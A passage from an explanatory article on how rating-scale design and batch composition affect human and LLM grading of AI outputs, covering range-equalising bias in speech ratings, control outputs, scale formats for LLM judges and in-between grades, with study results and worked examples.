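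Reversals of order can also mean that the batch changes what people perceive, not just how they use the scale. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* cites such reversals in ratings of similarity and attractiveness as evidence that this sometimes happens. In the threshold model, both x and the thresholds would then move, so telling graders to keep their thresholds fixed would solve only part of the problem.

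### Range-equalising bias in ratings of synthetic speech

The best evidence from AI outputs comes from synthetic speech. Researchers there call listeners' tendency to use the whole scale, however good or bad the clips are, range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it with clips from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters from more than a decade of research, along with some recordings of real people. In an earlier test, 304 listeners had rated all of these together. Cooper and Yamagishi kept the top half of the sources by mean score, then halved the set three more times, leaving 11. Two hundred new listeners, all native English speakers, each rated clips from only one of the four sets, on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

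None of the clips from the top 11 sources had received a 1 in the original test, but many listeners who heard only those 11 sources gave 1s. The lowest-ranked source in that set, a synthesiser from 2011, fell by 1.28 points. The largest drops in the other three sets were between 0.89 and 1.11, so narrowing the set further did not steadily increase the drops.

| Sources in the set | Largest drop in mean score | Significantly different pairs in the original test | Significantly different pairs in the new test |
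|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.05 | 2,400 | 1,823 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 354 | 562 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 61 | 152 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 2 | 25 |

The narrower sets also separated similar sources better. The set of 93 was the exception, but it had only 128 ratings per source, compared with 304 in the original test. The set of 11 had 384, too small an increase to explain the rise from 2 significantly different pairs to 25. However, those ratings came from only 24 listeners, so a few people's tastes may have made some differences look more certain than they are.

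Part of the drop in scores could have other causes. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the sets by the original scores, and a source whose first score was high by chance would tend to score lower in any second test. With 304 ratings, though, chance should move a mean by only about 0.06 points. The new listeners may also have been stricter than the old ones, but that can't explain the whole drop either, because the synthesiser that lost 1.28 points in the set of 11 lost only 0.89 in the set of 23, and both groups were native English speakers.

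Listeners adapted only partly to the batch. Those who heard only the best sources still chose high scores more often than low ones, presumably because they had heard synthetic voices before and brought some standard with them. Range-frequency theory in its simple form does not include such a standard.

### When a stronger model joins the batch

In 2022 Le Maguer, King and Harte repeated part of a speech synthesis competition from 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi report that when listeners rated three of the old systems together with four modern ones, the old systems scored a point lower than before. The old systems kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

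Range-frequency theory predicts both changes. Suppose a batch contains only an old chatbot's answers, spread evenly from 40 to 60. An answer at 45 gets a 2 and one at 55 gets a 4. If an equal number of answers from a new chatbot join the batch, spread evenly from 60 to 80, the answer at 45 falls to 1.5 and the one at 55 to 2.5. The gap between their ratings has halved, so detecting it takes about four times as many graders.

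Grading each chatbot in its own batch has the opposite problem. Each set of answers then fills its own range evenly, so both chatbots average 3.0, instead of the 2.0 and 4.0 they average in a mixed batch. A developer who grades only the current model each month could see flat ratings while the model improves, because the thresholds rise with the quality of the answers. Real graders don't adapt completely, so their ratings would show some of the improvement.

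Published scores for the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 may show the same effect over several years. Its first paper reported a mean of 4.53 in 2018, a study in 2020 reported 4.20, and one in 2022 reported 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these tests had different listeners, sentences and training data, so the decline proves little. But we would expect such a decline if researchers kept comparing the system with better and better rivals.

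*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) therefore advises researchers to include a rival system in their own test rather than copy its mean score from another paper. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that separates the sounds in a recording, has listeners compare several outputs side by side and rate each on an absolute scale, but warns that even these scores depend on context.

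### Control outputs

Developers can keep the range of quality nearly the same across batches by adding the same two control outputs to each, one very bad and one very good, without telling the graders. The table again shows what range-frequency theory predicts for the two chatbots, this time with w at 0.5 and a few control outputs of quality 0 and 100.

| Batch | Grade of the answer at 45 | Grade of the answer at 55 |
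|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Old and new chatbots | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Old chatbot, with controls | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Old and new chatbots, with controls | 2.15 | 2.85 |

With the controls, the answer at 55 loses 0.75 points instead of 1.5. They can't prevent the remaining loss because the new answers still change that answer's rank. Similarly, an experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi cite found that, with the controls held constant, scores still depended on whether the test contained more high-quality or more low-quality clips. A drawback of widely spaced controls is that they shrink the gap between the two answers in the old chatbot's own batch from 2 points to 1.2.

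The experiment used MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several versions of the same recording together, usually from 0 to 100. The versions include an undamaged copy (the reference) and one or more deliberately degraded copies (the anchors). Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, changed the method so that listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed anchor and reference. Other systems can't affect the score because the listener doesn't hear them in that test.

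Lechler and Balić tested the new method on codecs, programs that compress speech, and treated ordinary MUSHRA scores as correct. In a comparison of four similar codecs, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.53 points out of 100. Both methods also detected a difference between two of the codecs that five-category ratings missed. The close match slightly overstates how well the methods agree, because the researchers had rescaled the new scores using the anchor and reference scores from the ordinary test.

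In their second experiment, with a low-quality anchor, one of four good codecs scored worse than a rival when listeners heard it alone, but not when they heard all the codecs together. Collecting more responses did not remove this discrepancy, but using a better anchor did, and the two methods no longer differed significantly for any codec. The better anchor also lowered the codecs' scores and made most codecs easier to tell apart, though it brought the best two closer together. Replacing the control outputs therefore changes the scale, so a developer who does this should regrade some old outputs before comparing results.

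Rescaling can correct part of a shift between batches. Let a and t be the present mean grades of the low and high controls, and A and T their means in the first batch. An output with a mean of s becomes

s′ = A + (s − a) × (T − A) / (t − a)

If the controls averaged 1.4 and 4.8 in January but 1.2 and 4.2 in June, a June mean of 3.0 becomes 3.4 on the January scale.

But controls at the two ends can miss a shift in the middle. In the table, controls of quality 0 and 100 would get a 1 and a 5 in both batches, so rescaling would change nothing, even though the grade for the answer at 55 fell by 0.75 points. The grade for the answer at 45 fell by only 0.25, so developers also need controls at several levels in the middle. If single grades have a standard deviation of 0.8, they need about 40 grades of a control output in each batch to detect a shift of half a point.

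Controls are also harder to choose for text. A codec can do no better than reproduce the undamaged recording, but no answer to a medical question sets such a limit, so a stronger chatbot may outperform the best control and widen the range again.

### Labelled reference examples

Graders aren't told which outputs are controls, but they know that a reference example shows what a category means, and that knowledge can affect the grade. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a group of listeners gave recordings with the high frequencies removed much lower scores when the recordings served as anchors than when they appeared among others of the same type. The paper attributes this to the training, which had explicitly mentioned "anchors", but the neighbouring recordings also differed between the two situations and may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who shows graders an example of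 a 2 would do better to point out its faults than to call it "the bad answer".

People can also fail to use a reference. Stewart, Brown and Chater's *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* describes experiments from 1954 in which Garner gave people a reference loudness and six tones, and asked which tones were less than half as loud as the reference. They couldn't tell, and their answers depended entirely on the range of the six tones. This standard is unusually hard to apply because the reference doesn't show what half its loudness sounds like. A reference example for a rating of 4 is easier to use if graders can check an answer against it point by point, for instance by looking for the same warning about side effects. If the example only conveys a general level of quality, their ratings are more likely to depend on the range of answers in the batch.

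### Random order and separate graders

Random order solves a narrower problem. If a chatbot's answers always come right after those of a much worse one, the previous answer shifts all its grades in the same direction. Shuffling the answers separately for each grader spreads this effect over all the chatbots, so it mostly cancels in the averages, though it remains as noise in individual grades. Stewart and colleagues point out that experimenters who shuffle and then average discard the information that would reveal such effects, so developers should record the order in which each grader saw the outputs.

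Shuffling does not correct for the make-up of the batch, since every grader still sees the same outputs by the end. It can also give graders different thresholds early on, if one happens to start with three excellent answers and another with three poor ones. A short practice round that covers the expected range of quality gives them a more similar start. Lechler and Balić's five-category ratings ranked three clearly different codecs correctly. They suspect that this kind of practice helped, along with including a good and a bad control clip among the rated ones.

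The most drastic remedy is to give each grader a single output, so that there is no batch, but this can go badly. In a 1999 study by Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221. The 9 received higher ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) found that the result reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and on a slider without numbers. People using the 1-to-10 scale had apparently judged 9 against the numbers on it, where 9 is nearly the largest. Graders who see only one output still compare it with something, and the developer has less control over that comparison than over the outputs in a batch.

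## Changing the scale when people and LLMs grade generated text

Much of the evidence on rating scales comes from people who rated shops, foods or sounds. Researchers who grade computer-written text began testing their own scales around 2011, at first by replacing a list of categories with a continuous line. Newer experiments change the scale in an LLM grader's instructions, so it is practical to grade thousands of texts on many scales.

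### Categories or a continuous line

Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a scale of seven labelled categories with a line that had no marks between its ends. Graders moved a pointer along the line, and the computer recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100. Twenty-two university staff graded weather forecasts written by ten programs and by people. Eight students graded short descriptions meant to pick out one object from a set of pictures. Each grader used only one of the two scales.

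| Texts and criterion | Agreement, seven categories | Agreement, line | Significant differences between writers, seven categories | Significant differences between writers, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.497 | 0.485 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.533 | 0.480 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |
| Descriptions, adequacy | 0.598 | 0.471 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Descriptions, fluency | 0.640 | 0.676 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |

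Agreement here is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all graders put the texts in the same order. Grades on the line showed 73 differences in all and grades in the categories showed 69, which is too close to favour either scale. The only large gap in agreement was for adequacy, and it nearly disappeared when the same students graded on the line again and their agreement reached 0.595. The programs' mean grades on the two scales correlated at about 0.95, so a developer would have drawn much the same conclusions from either. This fits the coarseness formula, by which seven categories lose only about 2% of the variance.

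Belz and Kow also compared the adequacy grades with how well other people had found the right object from each description. That success correlated with the grades at 0.91 when graders used categories, and at 0.87 and 0.93 in the two rounds when they used the line. The graders strongly preferred the line.

Later experiments reported bigger advantages for continuous scales, but they changed more than the scale. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013), crowd workers graded translations on a continuous scale. Cohen's κ rose by up to 0.101 for workers' agreement with their own earlier grades, and by up to 0.144 for agreement between workers. The gains came from standardising the scores and from quality checks that a continuous scale makes possible, so they don't show that a continuous scale by itself makes people more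 consistent.

Researchers standardise scores by subtracting each worker's mean and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. This removes differences in how harshly workers grade and how much of the scale they use. It also removes real differences in quality if one worker received better translations, so every worker needs a similar mix.

In 2018 Novikova, Dušek and Rieser introduced RankME, in which graders see several outputs together and give each a number on a continuous scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which used RankME to compare 20 text generators and a baseline, reports that it produces significantly more consistent grades than other methods. Since RankME combines a continuous scale with side-by-side comparison, either could explain the greater consistency. Graders also graded naturalness and quality in separate tasks.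 Those grading naturalness did not see the data the text was supposed to express, so they couldn't mark a fluent sentence down for getting a fact wrong.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested four ways of grading chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 crowd workers for each method. One group used six categories. Two groups scored replies relative to a human-written reply with a preset score, which was always 100 for one group and calculated by a formula for the other. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

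| Method | Reliability, readability | Reliability, coherence | Correlation between the two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Numbers, human reply scored 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Numbers, human reply scored by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for absolute agreement. When differences in how severely workers rated are left out, the six-category scale's reliability rises from 0.59 to 0.75 for readability and from 0.77 to 0.83 for coherence, slightly above the formula-scored method's 0.81. Much of the six-category scale's disadvantage therefore came from workers placing their thresholds differently. A scored reference example would reduce these differences on any scale.

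The last column gives another reason for doubt. A reply can be easy to read and have nothing to do with the conversation, so there is no reason to expect readability and coherence ratings to correlate. They barely did when workers used six categories. When workers could see the scored human reply, they rated both qualities nearly the same, perhaps because they were judging how closely each reply resembled the human one. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the given score influenced the workers. If so, the workers' grades were more reliable but less informative about what was wrong with a reply.

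Santhanam and Shaikh describe their result as consistent with Belz and Kow's, but in the earlier experiment the continuous scale produced higher agreement for only one of the four criteria. Together, the early studies show that a continuous scale works about as well as seven categories, and that scored examples, quality checks and standardising may matter more than the choice of scale.

### How translation campaigns changed their scales

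Researchers compare machine translation systems in yearly campaigns at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2006 and 2007, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*, people graded how well each translation kept the meaning and how fluent it was, both in five categories. In later campaigns, people ranked five translations at a time. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) explain in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that these rankings were hard to interpret as comparisons between two systems. In 2016 the organisers tried grading single translations from 0 to 100, and by 2018 they relied on these grades completely.

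Gehrmann and colleagues report that, as systems improved, grades from 0 to 100 became unreliable for high-quality translations, and graders often ranked human translations below machine ones. The 2021 evaluation therefore used experts who marked individual errors, and they correctly ranked the human translations first. Because both the graders and their task changed, this result doesn't show how much of the problem came from the scale. But the earlier graders had 101 numbers to choose from, so a shortage of categories can't explain why they often ranked human translations lower.

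Confirming small differences on such a scale also takes many judgements. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation by Wei and Jia that detecting a one-point difference out of 100 in a WMT campaign would take 10,000 judgements, even from perfect annotators. The scale can record a one-point difference between two translations, but the quality of a system's output varies so much from sentence to sentence that its mean score is uncertain by more than one point.

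### Three numeric ranges for people and LLMs

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six LLMs grade the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six existing test sets, 25 from each. The tasks included grading pairs of sentences for similarity, comments for toxicity, and summaries and chatbot answers for quality. Every student graded every item on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart, with the items in a new order each time.

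Both groups could use fractions on every scale. A student who placed an answer between 3 and 4 on the shortest scale could write 3.5, the equivalent of 70 on the longest. The experiment therefore changed the range of numbers but not the number of categories, so it can't show whether six whole-number categories work better than eleven.

| Scale | Reliability of the twelve people | Reliability of the six LLMs | Agreement between people and LLMs |
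|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

All the figures are ICCs for absolute agreement. The first two columns give the reliability of each group's mean grade. The standard formula for averaging over graders implies that a single student's grades would have had a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three scales. The last column compares the students' mean grade for each item with the LLMs' mean grade.

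Li and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs agree best on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the scale from 0 to 10. They give no margins of error. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale (0.853), from 0.74 to 0.85 for the 0–10 scale (0.805) and from 0.79 to 0.88 for the third scale (0.840). These intervals overlap heavily, but the differences between scales may be less uncertain than the overlap suggests, because the same items appeared on all three scales and an unusual item would affect every figure. The difference between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales would be significant if the sampling errors of their figures had a correlation above about 0.54, which is plausible. For the difference between the 0–5 scale and the third scale to be significant, the correlation would have to exceed 0.96.

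Agreement also depended on the task:

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

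Sentence similarity did best on the 0–100 scale, and chatbot answers did best on the 0–10 scale, which came last for the other five tasks. All of these rankings are uncertain because each task had only 25 items. For example, the interval for chatbot answers on the 0–10 scale runs from about 0.24 to 0.78, which includes the results for the other two scales.

If the three scales were equally good and the tasks independent, one scale would come last in at least five of six tasks about 5% of the time. But the tasks were not independent, because the same twelve people graded them all. The reliability of the six men's grades fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while the six women's stayed at 0.93. A few men who graded carelessly in one round could have produced much of the result. It would also be odd for a range of 10 to cause problems that a range of 100 does not.

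The choice of LLM made more difference than the choice of scale. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. Some disagreements had little to do with the scale. One item attributed the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to the novelist Michael Cunningham. Students gave it a mean grade of 3.07 out of 5 for truthfulness, while the LLMs' mean was 0. A student who didn't know the source might well choose a middle grade whatever the scale's range.

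The LLMs' reliability as a group was high when the tasks were pooled, but it varied by task. On the scale from 0 to 5, it was 0.969 for sentence similarity but only 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries. The students reached 0.899 for chatbot answers and 0.930 for summaries. Pooling the tasks makes the LLMs look more consistent because the pooled items differ more from one another.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

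Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how far an LLM's grades depend on the scale. Five LLMs graded the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The sixteen scales varied in three ways: whether they used whole numbers or decimals, whether they had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and whether they included negative values. The researchers converted all grades to a 0–1 range, then compared scales that differed in only one of these ways.

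| What changed | Average shift in the grade | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The categories in the last column are the bottom, middle and top thirds of the converted range. For toxicity, they represent comments that are not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. If a moderation team changed one feature of its scale, about a fifth of its texts could therefore move between categories, even with the same texts and LLM.

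Some of this movement comes from rounding. Suppose an LLM had a fixed score for each text, and the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. On a three-point scale of whole numbers, it could give only the equivalent of 0, 0.5 or 1, so rounding would shift its grades by 0.125 on average. Rounding would also move 17% of texts to another third of the scale. For example, a text at 0.30 belongs to the bottom third but rounds to 0.5. Jo and colleagues found a shift of 0.146 between whole numbers and decimals on three-point scales, so rounding could explain most of that shift.

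On 21-point scales, rounding would shift grades by about 0.013 and move fewer than 2% of texts into a different category. The actual shift was 0.078, and between 18% and 20% of texts changed category, so something other than rounding must explain most of the change. Part of it may be chance, because LLMs often give different grades when they grade the same text twice. The researchers did not measure this by grading texts twice on the same scale, so 0.10 is an upper estimate of the scale's effect.

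Toxicity was the least stable task. Depending on which feature changed, 29% to 40% of comments moved to another category, compared with 13% to 15% of the political sentences and 8% to 10% of the film reviews. Negative numbers shifted the toxicity ratings most. On decimal scales that included them, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on decimal scales without them.

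The LLMs apparently treated 0 as "not toxic" even where the scale continued below it, although the instructions told them to use the lowest number when a comment showed no toxicity. An LLM that judges a comment to be 40% of the way from no toxicity to extreme toxicity might give it 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the top third. On a scale from 1 to 3, it would give the same comment 1.8, which converts to 0.4 and falls in the middle third. People had similar difficulty with negative numbers in the German survey about success in life.

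Detailed rubrics made almost no difference. In half of the tests, the LLM graded several aspects of the text, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, before giving an overall grade. The average shift and the share of texts that changed category stayed within 0.007 of their values without a rubric. A rubric can define an insult without specifying which number a mild insult deserves. More reasoning before the grade reduced the average shift only slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016 in the three models tested.

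Grades can be stable without being informative. The LLMs put 44% to 67% of the political sentences in the middle third, and an LLM that put every sentence there would never change its grades. Jo and colleagues therefore also compared the grades with existing human labels. For film reviews, the three-point whole-number scales had the lowest correlations with people's ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95.

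For political leaning, shorter whole-number scales did better. The score for matching the labels (1 is perfect) fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. But the labels described the news outlet rather than the sentence, and they had only three values (left, centre and right), so the comparison could hardly reveal any advantage of a finer scale. Jo and colleagues recommend checking important results on at least one other scale. Like Schwarz and colleagues, they advise against negative numbers for qualities such as toxicity.

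### One overall grade or several separate grades

Another way to change the rubric is to split one overall grade into several. Huynh and colleagues tested this with two LLM graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on student essays and on chatbots' responses to detailed instructions. Experts had given each chatbot response an overall grade from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met particular requirements. The table shows Kendall's τ between the LLM's grades and the experts'. It is 0 when their orderings are unrelated and higher when they order more pairs of items the same way.

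| What the LLM gave | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall grade, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no answers, all questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes-or-no answers, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no answers, one at a time with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking the questions one at a time made a large difference. When an LLM received them all together, it said "yes" far too often, perhaps because each answer influenced the next. The LLM also graded most essay criteria better when it graded them separately. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) likewise send each word in a new query when they use LLMs to rate words in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. For batch grading, they suggest running the list in two different orders and suspecting that the grades influence each other if the two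 sets correlate below 0.96.

The overall grades appear to beat the yes-or-no answers, but the rows use different human standards, and τ may favour the overall grade. If τ was calculated on single answers, as the description of the method suggests, the experts' ratings had only two values. An LLM's finer scores can't match all the resulting ties, so τ can reach only about 0.71 when half the answers are "yes", compared with about 0.89 for five equally common grades. The table is therefore weak evidence against splitting an overall grade into yes-or-no questions.

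Grading essays on separate criteria had mixed results. On the first of three topics, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 on the overall grade and ranged from 0.362 to 0.497 on the separate criteria. On the other two topics, its agreement was higher on the overall grade than on any separate criterion. Huynh and colleagues think splitting the overall rubric helped on the first topic because that rubric was so complex, while the other two were simple enough to use whole.

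A developer who splits a grade into parts also has to decide how to combine them. For essays, the researchers counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under this rule, an essay with grades of 5, 5 and 3 does not beat one with 2, 2 and 4. The rule avoids choosing weights, but a single disputed criterion can cancel a clear advantage. The researchers scored responses to instructions by the share of requirements met, weighting each requirement equally.

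The LLMs' overall grades agreed with their own combined criterion grades more closely than people's did. For GPT-4o without added examples, τ was between 0.75 and 0.85, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLM has a consistent idea of essay quality, and note that the human overall and criterion grades came from different people. The closer agreement could also mean that the LLM forms one general impression and repeats it for each criterion, so that the separate grades add little.

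Adding three graded essays and some extra context helped GPT-4o much more than Llama. GPT-4o's agreement with people improved significantly on all 13 essay criteria. On word choice in the first topic, for instance, τ rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's agreement improved significantly on only two criteria and fell significantly on three. For the responses to instructions, examples raised both LLMs' agreement with people on the overall grade, but not significantly.

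When the researchers gave GPT-4o three examples for the overall essay grade instead of 10 to 18, its agreement fell on two topics and rose on the third. Only the examples for the two topics where agreement fell had included explanations of their grades. Explanations may help an LLM grade more than the example grades alone do, although the rubrics also differed in other ways.

### Averaging over an LLM's possible grades

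Huynh and colleagues did not simply record the number that the LLM wrote. Before an LLM writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. A developer with access to these probabilities can average the numbers:

r = Σ p(k) × k / Σ p(k)

In an example from Conde and colleagues, an LLM gives a word a 3 with probability 0.12, a 4 with probability 0.45 and a 5 with probability 0.43. Weighting each grade by its probability gives an average of 0.36 + 1.80 + 2.15 = 4.31. If a second item had probabilities of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12 for the same grades, its average would be 3.69. Both items would get a 4 if the developer recorded only the most likely grade, but their averages differ.

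The division by Σ p(k) matters when the LLM might write something other than a grade. If half of the probability goes to a refusal or a comment, the formula ignores that half and averages the rest. The result can look like an ordinary grade even when the LLM was likely to refuse, so a developer should also record the total probability of the grades.

This average is what the mean would approach if the developer repeatedly sampled grades from the LLM. It works like the averages over noisy graders described earlier, except that a hundred people make partly independent judgements, while a hundred grades from one LLM share its mistakes. If the LLM tends to grade long answers higher, the average will keep that bias, even when it is reported to two decimal places.

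The method needs each grade on the scale to be a single token. A number such as 4.25 usually takes several tokens, so the LLM's probabilities for the first token don't describe the whole grade. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. If an LLM writes out its reasoning before grading, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, and another attempt might produce different reasoning and a different grade.

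Asking the LLM to write decimals is simpler but less dependable. Conde and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o estimated the ages at which people learn words. It tended to give whole numbers even when the instructions allowed decimals, and even after further training on 2,000 human ratings that contained them. The grades Jo and colleagues collected also clustered at whole numbers and at the middle of the scale. If an LLM uses only ten of 101 possible grades, the scale gives little more detail than one with ten grades.

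Even when an LLM uses many different numbers, the extra digits may not reflect quality. Multiplying every grade by 20 turns a difference of 0.1 into 2, but it also multiplies the noise by 20, so detecting the difference takes just as many grades. As with people's grades, an average can also hide a split between high and low grades.

A developer can test whether the decimals in average grades reflect quality by using pairs of outputs that received the same whole-number grade. If they do, people should usually give the higher grade to the output with the higher average. Otherwise, the averages and the human grades will put the outputs in the same order in about half of the pairs. With 100 pairs and no ties in the human grades, chance alone would usually produce between 40 and 60 matches.

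## Giving grades between the labelled levels

Suppose a rubric for answers about medicines gives a 3 for the right dose and a 4 if the answer also mentions every dangerous interaction. A patient's medicines have three dangerous interactions, and an answer gives the right dose but mentions only two of the interactions. A grader who can use only whole numbers has to give it a 3, the same grade as an answer that gives the right dose and mentions no interactions.

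The grader could record the difference with a plus (3+), a half point (3.5) or a decimal (3.7), each of which places the answer between two levels. The grader could instead mark both 3 and 4 as acceptable, which means that either grade would be defensible.

### Where the extra thresholds fall

In the threshold model, in-between grades add thresholds, and their positions depend on the notation. With whole numbers, the threshold between 3 and 4 is at 3.5. Half points replace it with two thresholds, at 3.25 and 3.75. Pluses and minuses keep the threshold at 3.5 and add others at about 3.17 and 3.83. The table shows the grades an output with a quality of exactly 3.5 would get if graders' noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

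| Notation | Most common grades for this output |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 3 (50%), 4 (50%) |
| Half points | 3.5 (60%), 3 (20%), 4 (20%) |
| Plus and minus | 3+ (37%), 4− (37%), 3 (12%), 4 (12%) |

Half points let graders who can't decide between 3 and 4 give a 3.5 instead of choosing arbitrarily. Pluses and minuses still require that choice, but a wrong one produces a smaller error, because 3+ and 4− are only a third of a point apart. Pluses and minuses also keep new grades comparable with old ones. If graders choose the whole number first and then add a sign, a developer can drop the signs to recover the ordinary grades. This isn't possible with a 3.5, because the developer can't tell which whole number the grader would have chosen.

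Decimals add little beyond half points when graders are noisy. In the earlier example of two outputs at 3.6 and 3.8, half points would reduce the number of graders needed per output from 225 to about 200, and unrounded grades would reduce it only to 192.

In-between grades usually have no written description. One grader may add a plus to any answer they enjoyed reading, while another may add it only to answers that almost reach the next level. Graders may therefore disagree more about where the in-between grades begin than about where the labelled levels begin.

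### Pluses and minuses on school essays

Penny, Johnson and Gordon (2000), in *Using rating augmentation to expand the scale of an analytic rubric*, tested adding pluses and minuses to grades on 120 essays from a writing test for 11th-grade students in the US state of Georgia. Raters graded four aspects of each essay on four-level scales, with benchmark papers as reference examples for each level. They chose a level, then added a plus if the essay seemed slightly better than that level's benchmark papers or a minus if it seemed slightly worse. This tripled the number of possible grades without requiring new benchmark papers.

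Most measures of reliability between raters tended to improve, but raters gave identical or neighbouring grades less often. Penny and colleagues attribute the drop in agreement to the larger number of possible grades. Both changes can occur even if raters judge exactly as well as before. Suppose the essays' qualities cover four categories evenly and each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Leaving aside effects at the ends of the scale, the threshold model gives these figures for two raters:

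| | Four grades | Twelve grades |
|---|---|---|
| Identical grades | 57% | 23% |
| Identical or neighbouring grades | 98% | 62% |
| Correlation between the raters | 0.85 | 0.89 |

When raters can give grades between the labelled levels, a 3 and a 3+ count as a disagreement, though both raters would have given a 3 using the labelled levels alone. A developer who requires exact agreement on at least half of the outputs would reject the twelve-grade scale, even though it separates the essays better.

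The researchers also found some evidence that grades for separate aspects of writing could become reliable enough to give teachers feedback on their students' strengths and weaknesses. This use is demanding because errors in a single aspect's grade are not averaged out across other grades. The result may not apply to rubrics without reference examples, since the Georgia raters had actual essays to compare against when judging what was "slightly better".

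### Matching work to ranked specimens

Teachers were using examples in this way long before modern rubrics. In 1910 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published a handwriting scale made up of samples of children's writing in order of quality. A teacher compared a pupil's page with the samples to find the closest match. Milo Hillegas published a similar scale for English compositions in 1912, with ten specimens valued from 0 to 937. He based the values on judges' comparisons, placing two compositions 100 points apart if 75% of judges considered one better than the other.

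Two neighbouring specimens near the middle of Hillegas's scale had values of 474 and 585. A teacher could give about 530 to a composition that seemed halfway between them, and the number would indicate how often judges would prefer the composition to either specimen. If judges' errors follow a bell curve, about 77% of judges would prefer the specimen at 585 to the one at 474, but only 65% would prefer a composition at 530 to the one at 474. One teacher's in-between grade is therefore quite uncertain, though the teacher is still more likely than not to rank the composition correctly against either specimen.

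*Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* later tested a similar method on texts by upper-elementary pupils. Raters compared each text with a scale of benchmark texts. Their ratings agreed with holistic and analytic grades, but varied less between raters and depended less on the writing task. One set of benchmarks also worked equally reliably for different tasks, at least within a genre. A developer might therefore be able to reuse example summaries for new topics, but should probably choose new examples for poems.

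### What rounding costs forecasters

Probability forecasts provide a stronger test of whether fine distinctions carry information, because researchers can later check them against what happened. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasters' percentages to the midpoints of two, three or seven ranges, to imitate the vaguer language of intelligence reports. The three ranges correspond to low, moderate and high confidence.

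They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding raised the score on average.

| Forecasters | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
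|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
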